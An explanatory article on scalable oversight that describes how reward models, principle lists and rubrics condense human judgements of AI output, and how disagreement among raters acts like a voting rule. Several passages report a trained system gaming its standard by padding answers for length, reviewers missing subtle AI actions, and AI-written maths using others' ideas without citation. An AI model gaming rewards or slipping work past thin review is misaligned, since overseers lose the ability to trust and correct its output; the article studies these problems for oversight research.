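# Using AI to Summarise Human Feedback When People Cannot Judge the Work Directly

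## What does it mean to summarise human feedback, and why do it?

Summarising human feedback means having an AI condense people's judgements of AI output into a standard that a computer can apply to output nobody has looked at. The standard may be a model that gives scores, a list of principles in plain language, or a marking guide. Developers use these standards to train and assess AI systems. The practice is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, also called "amplified oversight", which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge because it is too difficult or there is too much of it.

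Suppose a system writes a thousand research plans a day, and the three available experts can read only ten of them. The developers want the system to write better plans, so they need to know which ones are good. They can train the system on just the ten plans the experts read each day, which is far too slow, or they can find a way to use the experts' opinions of those ten to judge the other 990.

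Similar calculations apply to real projects. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) to write research plans, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after the training. They allowed 45 minutes for each comparison and had three experts make each one, so 100 comparisons came to 225 hours of expert time. The training used 6,872 research goals from machine-learning papers. With eight attempts at a goal in each round, a single pass through the goals gives about 55,000 plans. One expert comparing them two at a time, at 45 minutes per pair, would need roughly ten working years.

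The experts had no part in the training. A language model wrote a ten-item marking guide for each goal, based on the published paper the goal came from, and a copy of the original model marked the new plans against that guide. When the experts saw the results after training, 70 per cent of their verdicts favoured the trained model's plans.

### Training on human feedback, step by step

In the most common procedure, a person first compares two outputs for the same request, such as two plans for the same research goal, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a person would pick. The reward model gives each output a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction (the formula is in the next section). The developers then train the original system to produce high-scoring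 outputs through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many things and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. Once the reward model exists, scoring a thousand plans takes no more of the experts' time than scoring ten.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of how little human effort this can take. The researchers taught AI agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't compare the two. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The agent kept practising and the reward model kept updating while people made comparisons, so they could judge what the agent had most recently learned to do. They gave feedback on less than one per cent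 of what the agent did. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a backflip, which is hard to score with a handwritten formula.

Developers train a reward model instead of having people give the rewards themselves mainly because of cost. Christiano and colleagues were working with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out a subtler benefit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A separate reward model keeps the aim of the training apart from the behaviour of the system being trained, so when something goes wrong, developers can ask whether the aim was wrong or the system failed to learn it.

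The backflip is an easy case, though, because anyone can see in a few seconds whether a simulated robot has turned over in the air. Comparing research plans required a specialist, who was allowed 45 minutes per comparison. The fewer judgements people can make, the more the scores depend on how well those judgements carry over to work they haven't judged.

### Feedback summaries and grounding

A feedback summary is a condensed form of human feedback, produced by an AI, that can serve as a standard for new output. Human feedback here means any judgement people give on AI output, such as a choice between two answers, a score or a written comment. A reward model is a feedback summary in the form of numbers. Other summaries are written, such as principles and rubrics. A principle is a general statement of what makes one answer better than another ("prefer the plan that tests rival explanations"),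 and a rubric is a marking guide that lists criteria, sometimes with weights. To score output with a written summary, developers give the summary to an AI judge, a language model instructed to mark or compare outputs by it. The trained system is the system whose behaviour the resulting scores shape.

It is important that a feedback summary has grounding, meaning that people can trace it to human judgements, test it against them and correct it when the two disagree. For example, a rubric for the thousand plans might include the line "the plan must name a comparison group". People trace that line by finding the expert comments that led to it. Experts test it by reading some new plans and checking whether the ones that satisfy the line are better. If they are not, someone must be able to change or remove the line, and training must then use the corrected rubric.

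By this measure, the rubrics of Goel and colleagues are partly grounded. Experts rated 84 per cent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, which is a respectable result in a real test against human judgement. But the test was so expensive that the researchers ran it only once, after training. During training they tracked progress with a stronger language model, and they note that a developer training the most capable models has no stronger model to use. A language model also wrote the rubrics from published papers, before any expert had commented on an AI's plan, so they summarise human expertise but are human feedback only in a loose sense.

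Besides summarising people's feedback, AI can shorten an AI's work so that people can read it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of book summaries. To judge an AI's summary of a whole book, a person has to read the book. If the AI instead summarises each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries, a person can check any one stage without much reading. This helps people give more judgements, or better ones, but it doesn't determine how those judgements should apply to work that nobody checks, which is what a feedback summary is for. The two are often used together. An expert who reads a reliable two-page digest of a fifty-page plan can judge more plans, which gives the reward model or rubric more judgements to draw on. But if the digest leaves out a flaw, the expert may approve the plan without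 knowing about it, and that approval then goes into the feedback summary.

BlueDot Impact says there is no clear consensus on which of these methods count as scalable oversight. It treats constitutional AI as an arguable case. In that method, an AI judge applies a list of written principles in place of human raters, and BlueDot Impact says that Anthropic uses it to train its Claude models. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both claims about use can be true because the two sources define scalable oversight differently.

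### Where the idea came from

No single paper or group originated the approach. The term "scalable oversight" goes back at least to 2016. Bodkin and colleagues report that Dario Amodei and his co-authors defined the problem that year as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. Under this definition, people can judge the work, and the problem is how to use their limited time.

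The reward model that Christiano and colleagues described the following year had many forerunners. Their paper cites work on learning from human ratings and rankings from 2011 onwards. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of questioning people closely follows Wilson and colleagues, also from 2012. The earlier experiments used small problems or hand-picked features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks on much more complicated tasks.

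In 2018 Leike and colleagues set out a research programme for reward modelling that rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They noted exceptions to the second assumption. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging the easier task again, since an explanation tends to be easier to check than to write. They eventually wanted to extend the method to tasks too complex for people to evaluate directly. AI systems that people had already trained this way would help them judge the next system, an approach called recursive reward modelling, which a later section covers. They cautioned that success was not guaranteed.

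Leike and colleagues also set aside the large question of whose preferences the system should learn and how developers should combine them when people disagree. They considered only one system and one user. With three experts reading the plans, the question arises from the start.

### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

The three experts in the opening case are short of time. Any of them could judge any of the thousand plans in an hour. But if some of the plans rested on science that no living person understands, the experts would also lack the understanding to judge them, and more time or more experts would not help.

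The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem of scalable oversight to the cost of having people evaluate AI behaviour frequently and to the complexity of that behaviour. Many definitions since 2016 have stressed the complexity. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

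In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) thinks this emphasis misses the more central case. An AI system at work takes so many actions that its developers can spend only a tiny fraction of the project's labour budget on checking each one. Reviewers will miss any action too subtle to catch with that much labour, even if a team with the whole budget would eventually have understood it. He expects the first AI systems with the power to transform society to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could do something dangerous that an entire project could not understand, but very plausible that it could do something that a reviewer with, say, twenty minutes would miss. He grants that the distinction between what one reviewer would miss and what a whole project would miss disappears for actions so subtle that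 no budget would be enough to understand them.

One example, from the discussion under the post, is an AI agent told to fix a bug. It writes code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer must then decide how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole, which means understanding the relevant part of the program, the tests and the original request. A competent engineer can do this, but it would be hard to do for every change.

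A feedback summary clearly addresses the shortage of expert time. It predicts what the experts would say about each unread plan if they read it. The predictions may be bad, but the developers can check them by having the experts read a random sample of the unread plans. A summary also produces judgements immediately. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that produces too few judgements from oversight that produces them too late, as when an agent sits idle waiting for approval. A reward model or AI judge can help with both problems.

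However, lack of time makes the feedback itself worse, before anyone summarises it. BlueDot Impact mentions evaluators who approve whatever sounds right because checking would take too long, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to give high scores to what sounds right. Ten careful judgements may therefore be worth more than a hundred quick ones. Shlegeris raises the possibility that very capable models will learn more from each example, so the best way to train them would use far fewer and far more expensive judgements than developers use now. If so, the gap that a summary has to bridge would be narrower than a thousand to ten.

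The position is much weaker when the shortage is one of understanding. If nobody can judge a plan, there is no expert verdict for the summary to predict, and the developers cannot check its score by asking someone. The summary can only apply what it learned from plans that people did understand, and the developers have to hope that the same qualities make the incomprehensible ones good. They may, since sound reasoning and honest reporting of doubts ought to count for something in any plan. But no number of further judgements on easy plans can confirm that what the summary learned from them carries over to plans nobody understands.

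### The problem in 2026

In 2024, the concern that people wouldn't understand AI's work well enough to judge it was still mostly about the future. In a talk that year, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike said that people hired to look at chatbot answers could usually tell whether an answer was good, but that this would eventually stop being true. Two years later, the clearest problem is that people are short of time to review the work, most visibly in software.

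Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. To see how this much code affects human review, they examined proposed code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent on the others. Yet about 80 per cent of the changes with no detected AI use still had a formal review by a second person, as before. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and public projects may differ from work inside the laboratories, so these figures are only suggestive. They do fit Bodkin and colleagues' view that the volume of AI output threatens to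 overwhelm human oversight long before the output passes expert understanding.

In their view, AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. Their own remedy is an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent examiners without help from an AI, and work on that piece stops if they cannot. This limits the output to what people can understand. A feedback summary is meant to extend human judgement to output that people mostly won't read, so it requires a trust in the summary that the audit does not.

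Mathematics comes closer to the limits of what people can judge. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI model revises proof claim* that, after expert feedback, at least five of the ten proofs seemed likely to be correct, several were still under review, and one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

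By August OpenAI was announcing results that it said resolved or substantially advanced ten long-standing open problems, in a paper of nearly 250 pages called *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 of computing at its own prices. Mathematicians read the paper over the following days and complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. They understood the work well enough to recognise whose ideas it used, but it still took specialists days to find this problem in a set of ten results, and the model can produce more results for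 another $2,000.

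## How does an AI turn many human judgements into a standard?

Developers can turn human choices into a reward model, a list of principles or a rubric. All three usually start from records of people choosing between two answers, but each keeps different parts of those records.

Suppose the three experts from the opening case have made five choices. Each time, an expert read two plans for the same research goal, picked one and wrote down why.

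| Choice | Plan the expert picked | Plan the expert rejected | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer, names a comparison group | Shorter, names none | Comparison group |
| 2 | Longer, names a comparison group | Shorter, names none | Comparison group |
| 3 | Longer, says what could go wrong | Shorter, silent about risks | Frankness about risks |
| 4 | Longer, gives costs | Shorter, gives no costs | Costs |
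| 5 | Shorter, names a comparison group | Longer, names none | Comparison group |

In choices 3 and 4, both plans name a comparison group. The experts picked the longer plan four times out of five, though none gave length as a reason. Most methods use only the picks, not the last column.

### Reward models

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If plan A has the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and plan B has the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

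$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, a gap of 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the gap. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*, a score such as −14.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same request.

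The scores come from a neural network, and at first they are arbitrary. For each recorded choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the plan the person picked. If the model gave A a probability of 73 per cent, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, and the choices it predicted worst have the most influence. Because the network computes its scores from the text, an adjustment for one pair also changes the scores of similar plans, including plans nobody has read.

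The formula can also combine several people's opinions of the same pair. If three people out of four prefer A, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, which gives A a 75 per cent chance. The gap is the same whether the fourth person was careless or noticed a flaw that the others missed.

A very simple reward model might add up points for two features. If training gave 3 points for naming a comparison group and 1 point for being the longer plan, the picked plan would lead in all five choices. It would lead by 4 points in choices 1 and 2 (a 98 per cent chance of being picked), by 1 point in choices 3 and 4 (73 per cent) and by 2 points in choice 5 (88 per cent).

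It might next score two new plans that both name a comparison group, one padded and the other short but frank about what could go wrong. The padded plan would win by a point, although the expert in choice 3 was looking for frankness. A real reward model is a large network that could learn to reward frankness too. But the frank plan in choice 3 was also the longer one, so that choice doesn't show whether the expert cared about frankness or length. The error is also hard to correct, because the network has no separate entry for length that someone could delete. The reward model retains how strongly the record favours each picked plan, but not the reasons for the choices.

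### Principles

People can read a list of principles, which makes its errors easier to find. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to derive such a list from human choices, and several later papers build on it. Findeis and colleagues look for a short list of principles that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices as the people did, whereas Constitutional AI starts from principles that developers have written.

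Their method has five stages. First, a language model takes a pair of answers and the person's pick, and proposes principles that would explain the pick. For choice 1, it might propose "prefer the plan that names a comparison group" and "prefer the more detailed plan". Many of the proposals are near-duplicates because the model processes each pair separately. The second stage therefore converts each proposal into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the proposals into clusters. The third stage keeps one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.

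The fourth stage tests the remaining principles. An AI judge applies each principle to each pair and reports whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is not relevant. The method then counts how often each principle's verdicts match the human picks (hits) and how often they contradict them (misses). In the fifth stage, it throws out principles that don't help, as well as any that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by hits minus misses and keeps as many from the top as the developers want.

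In the example, the principle about comparison groups applies to three choices and is right about all three, for a net score of 3. "Prefer the more detailed plan" is right about four and wrong about one, so it also scores 3. The principles about risks and costs score 1 each. If the developers want only two principles, they get the ones about comparison groups and detail. This list leaves out two of the experts' three reasons, risks and costs, and includes detail, which none of them gave as a reason. But the mistake is written in plain English, so an expert who reads the list can remove it.

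Measuring how well a list of principles reproduces human choices is difficult because language models already share many human preferences. Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. An AI judge asked only for the better answer agreed with people about as often as a judge given a list of principles. The researchers therefore reversed all the human picks, so that the lists had to describe preferences the judge did not already have. With principles from 65 reversed pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed picks on 65 new pairs, compared with 27 per cent without the principles. With 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. A list can evidently carry information from the feedback to new cases if the judge is capable enough to follow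 it against its own preferences.

On ordinary data, the lists do only moderately well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three datasets with six combinations of models. On average, a judge using the resulting principles matched 64.5 per cent of human picks it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Findeis and colleagues themselves recommend a conventional reward model when accuracy matters most.

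Some of the error comes from weak candidate principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many principles fitted only the pair they came from, and that random selection could choose one of these to represent a whole cluster. It instead selects the principle nearest the cluster's centre. Clifford and colleagues drop poor principles early and have a model rewrite borderline ones, using examples of where each succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles apply to more pairs and are individually somewhat more accurate, but as a list they raised agreement with human choices by only about one percentage point, to 65.5 per cent.

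### Rubrics

A list of principles applies to every request, whereas a rubric can be specific to one. A rubric for a drug trial can ask for a placebo group, which would be useless in a plan to map the seabed. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. To get a single score from a rubric, an AI judge can mark the answer on each criterion and add up the marks:

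$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, *s* is the mark for criterion *c<sub>k</sub>* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is that criterion's weight. The simple reward model with 3 points for a comparison group and 1 for length was such a sum. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which deals with AI-generated images, also learns its weights from human preferences. It fits them by logistic regression, which uses the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry formula, and removes criteria that add little. The result is much like a reward model whose parts people can read.

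Language models can write rubrics in seconds, but many of those rubrics are misleading. In *C2* (2026), a small model wrote rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs of answers. It produced at least one helpful rubric and at least one misleading one for 4,903 of the pairs, and another model did so for 4,648. Developers who ask a model for a rubric therefore need a way to tell whether it is helpful or misleading.

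One way is to check each rubric against the human choice it is meant to explain. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, using a method called Auto-Rubric. A language model reads a pair of answers and the person's choice, then writes a rubric to explain that choice. An AI judge compares the two answers using the rubric. If the judge picks the answer the person rejected, the model revises the rubric and the judge tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar loop for images. It starts with five rubrics for each pair and discards any that still fail after the last attempt.

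*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts more work into the stage before the check. A model first describes the strengths and faults of each answer, quoting the relevant words from the request and the answer for every remark. A larger model then turns the differences into a short rubric, which is discarded if a judge using it fails to reproduce the original choice. Liu and colleagues want rubrics to be short because they found many redundant criteria in an existing collection, where most examples had at least seven. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy changed by no more than 0.42 percentage points.

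The check would catch some of the errors in the five choices. Suppose the model explains choice 5 with the criterion "the plan is more detailed". The judge then picks the longer plan, which the expert rejected, so the rubric fails. On a second attempt the model may notice the comparison group. For choice 3, however, "more detailed" passes immediately, because the plan the expert chose, which had the frank account of risks, was also the longer one. The check can't remove a wrong explanation that leads to the right plan. Requiring quotations doesn't solve this, because a model can quote the extra detail as easily as the passage about risks. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* calls the check a "weak safeguard" against errors that reinforce themselves.

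Some developers now train models for the result that the check tests. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model learns to write rubrics and another learns to judge with them, both with the aim of predicting the preferred answer. This should make the rubrics better at predicting, but the training does not reward a rubric for giving the person's actual reason.

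#### From many rubrics to one

Auto-Rubric produces rubrics pair by pair and then has to reduce the pile to a short standard for all requests. It converts each rubric into an embedding and looks for a set whose meanings differ as much as possible. The measure is the coding rate, which comes from information theory:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \left( I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} E^{\top} E \right)$$

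The columns of *E* are the embeddings, *n* is the number of rubrics, *I* is the identity matrix and *ε* is a tolerance that the researchers set. If *ε* is 1 and each embedding has length 1, a single rubric gives a coding rate of 0.35. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.35, while adding a rubric with an unrelated meaning raises it to 0.41. The method adds whichever rubric raises the rate most and stops when further additions raise it too little.

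This selection favours different criteria from those Inverse Constitutional AI would keep. Frankness and costs each explain only one of the five choices, but they are likely to be kept because they are unlike any other criterion. The final rubric could then contain all three of the experts' reasons, along with the mistaken criterion about detail. Because the selection ignores how often each criterion came up, the rubric doesn't show that the comparison group decided three choices and costs only one.

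In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the process stopped after 70 pairs of answers and left about 60 rubrics, which a language model arranged under five headings. With these rubrics in its instructions, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 80.9 per cent of the time on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models. A Skywork reward model built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues conclude that human preferences can be compressed very well.

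The 70 pairs contributed less than this comparison suggests. Qwen3-8B had already learned a good deal about what people like before it was given a rubric. Across four tests, it averaged 81.8 per cent without a rubric and 84.6 per cent with one. Rubrics from a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, with no human picks in it, did almost as well, at 84.4 per cent. Another Skywork reward model averaged 90.9 per cent, better than any of the rubric-guided judges.

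If 70 human choices and 70 choices by GPT-4 lead to rubrics that work equally well, the rubrics may depend more on what the models already knew than on the human choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* states that its aim is to draw out the knowledge of preferences that a model already holds. Developers could therefore trace each criterion back to a human choice and still have a standard that comes mostly from the model.

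Liu and colleagues needed only 3,000 pairs to train the model that writes the rubrics. The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 87.0 per cent over three tests, ahead of the conventional reward models they compared it with, although two of those models scored higher on the original RewardBench. But the 3,000 pairs come from a collection that draws partly on UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 scored. So for some pairs, a rubric that passed the check may have reproduced GPT-4's choice rather than a person's.

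### Using people's written comments

When people only pick the better of two answers, developers have to guess why. Asking for written comments removes some of the guessing. Wang and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, used a public dataset of about 41,000 examples. Each example had two answers to a request and up to three comments on each answer, written by people from a pool of more than 7,000. A language model extracted principles from every comment, each with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers then trained reward models to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle.

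In early trials the language model often produced principles that the comment did not support. Wang and colleagues therefore made it quote the words behind each principle, and a program rejected quotations that did not closely match the comment. This check removed 2.2 per cent of the principles. They also removed the 13.8 per cent that an answer met only partially, because "partially" could mean anything from a tenth to nine-tenths.

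The last filter kept a principle only if all the other people who commented on the answer had raised something similar, which the researchers measured with embeddings. This step accounted for most of the reduction from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The researchers accepted losing some correct principles in exchange for keeping fewer mistaken ones. The remaining principles tend to be broad, and more than half are a single word, such as "clarity".

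Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126 principles against the comments they came from. A majority agreed with the extracted principle and its verdict in 88.9 per cent of cases, though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another. This small exercise tested whether the principle matches what the person wrote, which the check on rubrics does not. Wang and colleagues also report that their reward models can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on similar data. Users can name the principle they want to apply, so a team could score plans for clarity and later for accuracy.

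The experts' comments on the five choices would give the principles "names a comparison group: yes", "says what could go wrong: yes" and "gives costs: yes". Length would not appear, because nobody mentioned it. The agreement filter also drops reasons that only one person gave. If all three experts commented on the plan in choice 4 and only one brought up costs, the filter would remove "gives costs: yes", even if that was the most useful remark anyone made.

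### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason

A principle can predict what people choose without being the reason they choose it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real dataset. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both chatbot answers ask politely what this means, and the person judging them prefers the second, which is longer and repeats the two nonsense words. The person's written comment was about tone. The first answer had asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which seemed dismissive. A principle favouring complete, detailed answers would have predicted the same choice.

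Findeis and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they tested principles that few people would defend. A judge told to pick the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 per cent of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots. On AlpacaEval, a rule of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to only 12 per cent of choices, but it matched 73 per cent of those. Findeis and colleagues doubt that people consciously followed rules like these. Longer answers may contain more of what people want. They also caution that their method shows correlation, not cause, and that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

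Clifford and colleagues report that different ways of finding principles can produce lists that differ substantially in content but reproduce human choices about equally well. Accuracy therefore cannot show which of these lists, if any, contains people's reasons for their choices.

The list's accuracy also depends on how its principles are combined. In the example, the two principles conflict on choice 5, where the comparison group favours one plan and detail favours the other. The list has no rule for resolving this, so an AI judge will apply one that nobody wrote down. Clifford and colleagues kept the principles the same and changed how they combined them. An AI judge with the whole list and a simple majority count of the principles reached the same verdict only 73 per cent of the time. When they gave single principles to different models, the models agreed about which answer a principle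 favoured in about 73 per cent of the cases where they considered it relevant. One model asked twice agreed with itself about 80 per cent of the time, so noise explains only part of this disagreement. With the rewritten principles, the AI judge and the majority count agreed 78 per cent of the time and were almost equally accurate. Developers who use the majority count can at least see how the principles produced each verdict.

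*Democratic ICAI*, a 2026 workshop paper, generates more possible reasons by simulating a debate between characters about why someone might have preferred one answer to another, then drawing principles from the debate. It reports that in tests on creative writing, this method captured people's preferences in more depth and nuance than Inverse Constitutional AI. A debate may well produce ideas that a single attempt would miss, such as frankness in choice 3. But the characters have no more access to the expert's reasons than the model that plays them, so choosing between the possible reasons still takes evidence from the people who made the choices.

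Bell and colleagues follow roughly the same stages as Inverse Constitutional AI, but they draw the proposed principles from reasons people wrote down. They also add general principles from a survey that asked people how AI should behave. When they showed 51 participants their list of ten principles and another ten from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 said they personally preferred the new list. The study does not show how much the written reasons contributed to this preference, because half of the new list came from the survey, which the older method did not use. Many participants said they liked the emphasis on facts, safety and fairness, which were all more common in the survey than in the written reasons. When another 50 participants rated the principles one at a time, they did not favour either set significantly more than the other.

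The survey can reveal principles that better explanations of the choices would miss. A choice between two answers only gives information about how they differ. If all the research plans ask patients for consent, no expert will pick a plan for that reason, and no principle about consent will emerge. Bell and colleagues found that fairness came up in 0.7 per cent of the reasons people gave for their choices, compared with 11.5 per cent of the survey answers. They then trained one model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its answers, compared with 11 per cent for the other model.

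People don't always know why they prefer something, so their written reasons can be unreliable. Changing one feature at a time would be a more direct test. The experts could compare two versions of a plan that have the same content but differ in length. If they pick the longer version no more than half the time, the principle about detail should be dropped. Old choices can rarely show whether the experts prefer length itself, because the plans in them differ in many ways at once.

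For plans like the ones the experts compared, a wrong reason may do little damage, since preferring the longer plan would have been right four times out of five. A wrong reason is more serious when developers use the standard for training, because the trained system can make every plan longer without making any better. Xie and colleagues found signs of this when they trained the same small model with different standards and tested it on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers. With a Skywork reward model as the standard, the trained model won 55.1 per cent of its comparisons, but this fell to 50.3 per cent after an adjustment for style, including length. With their rubrics, the figure rose from 54.2 to 57.0 per cent after the same adjustment. Their rubrics include clarity and conciseness, which may be why the model had less to gain from long answers.

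## What happens when the people giving feedback disagree?

The experts in the last section noticed different things about the plans, but their wishes didn't conflict. When people want opposite things, as they often do, a method that condenses their feedback into one standard also determines whose opinion prevails. It therefore works as a voting system, even if its developers don't think of it as one.

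Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. Sixty prefer A and would each be 1 unit better off with it. The other 40 prefer B and would each be 10 units better off with it. If everyone got A instead of B, the 60 would gain 60 units in total and the other 40 would lose 400, leaving people 3.4 units worse off on average. Their choices don't show how much each person gains or loses, so a reward model trained on them learns only that A won 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that into a lead for A of ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The lead would be the same however much or little the 40 stood to lose.

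The trained system will then tend to give A to everyone, including the people who would lose by it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The customers' incomes affect their feedback, but the reward model receives only the questions and answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context", which includes who made each judgement and which instructions they were following.

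### Voting by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *a* to *b*. The reward model's scores are different numbers, but they rank the answers in the same order.

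With two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, but adding a third answer can change the result. Suppose the same 100 people also judge an answer C, which all of them consider worse than B. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last, so A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In a majority vote between two answers, A would still beat either B or C by 60 to 40.

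B wins because the 40 put A last. A Borda count therefore reflects some strength of feeling, but only through the rankings, so last place counts the same whether those people would lose 10 units or 1,000. The result also depends on which answers the developers include in the comparisons.

The 60 could put A back in first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. A would then have 120 points, C 100 and B 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people giving feedback may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. They do not show that anyone does, and a person paid to compare random pairs of answers would rarely know enough about other people's votes to try it.

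The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any answer. Real training only approximates these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and keeps changing while people give feedback.

Disagreement distorts the ranking when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in that case, no method can be sure of finding the answer with the highest average benefit from people's choices alone, however many it has. If opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, as they might when raters are careless, preference learning still ranks answers by average benefit.

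Developers could ask people how much each answer matters to them, but then anyone could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ignoring strength of feeling hurts the 40 in the example, but it also prevents a few people from getting their way by claiming they would lose a million units.

### Predicting a range of scores

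Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives answer *a* an average score *μ*<sub>a</sub> and a standard deviation *σ*<sub>a</sub>, which measures how widely the scores would vary with the hidden context. The probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

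$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

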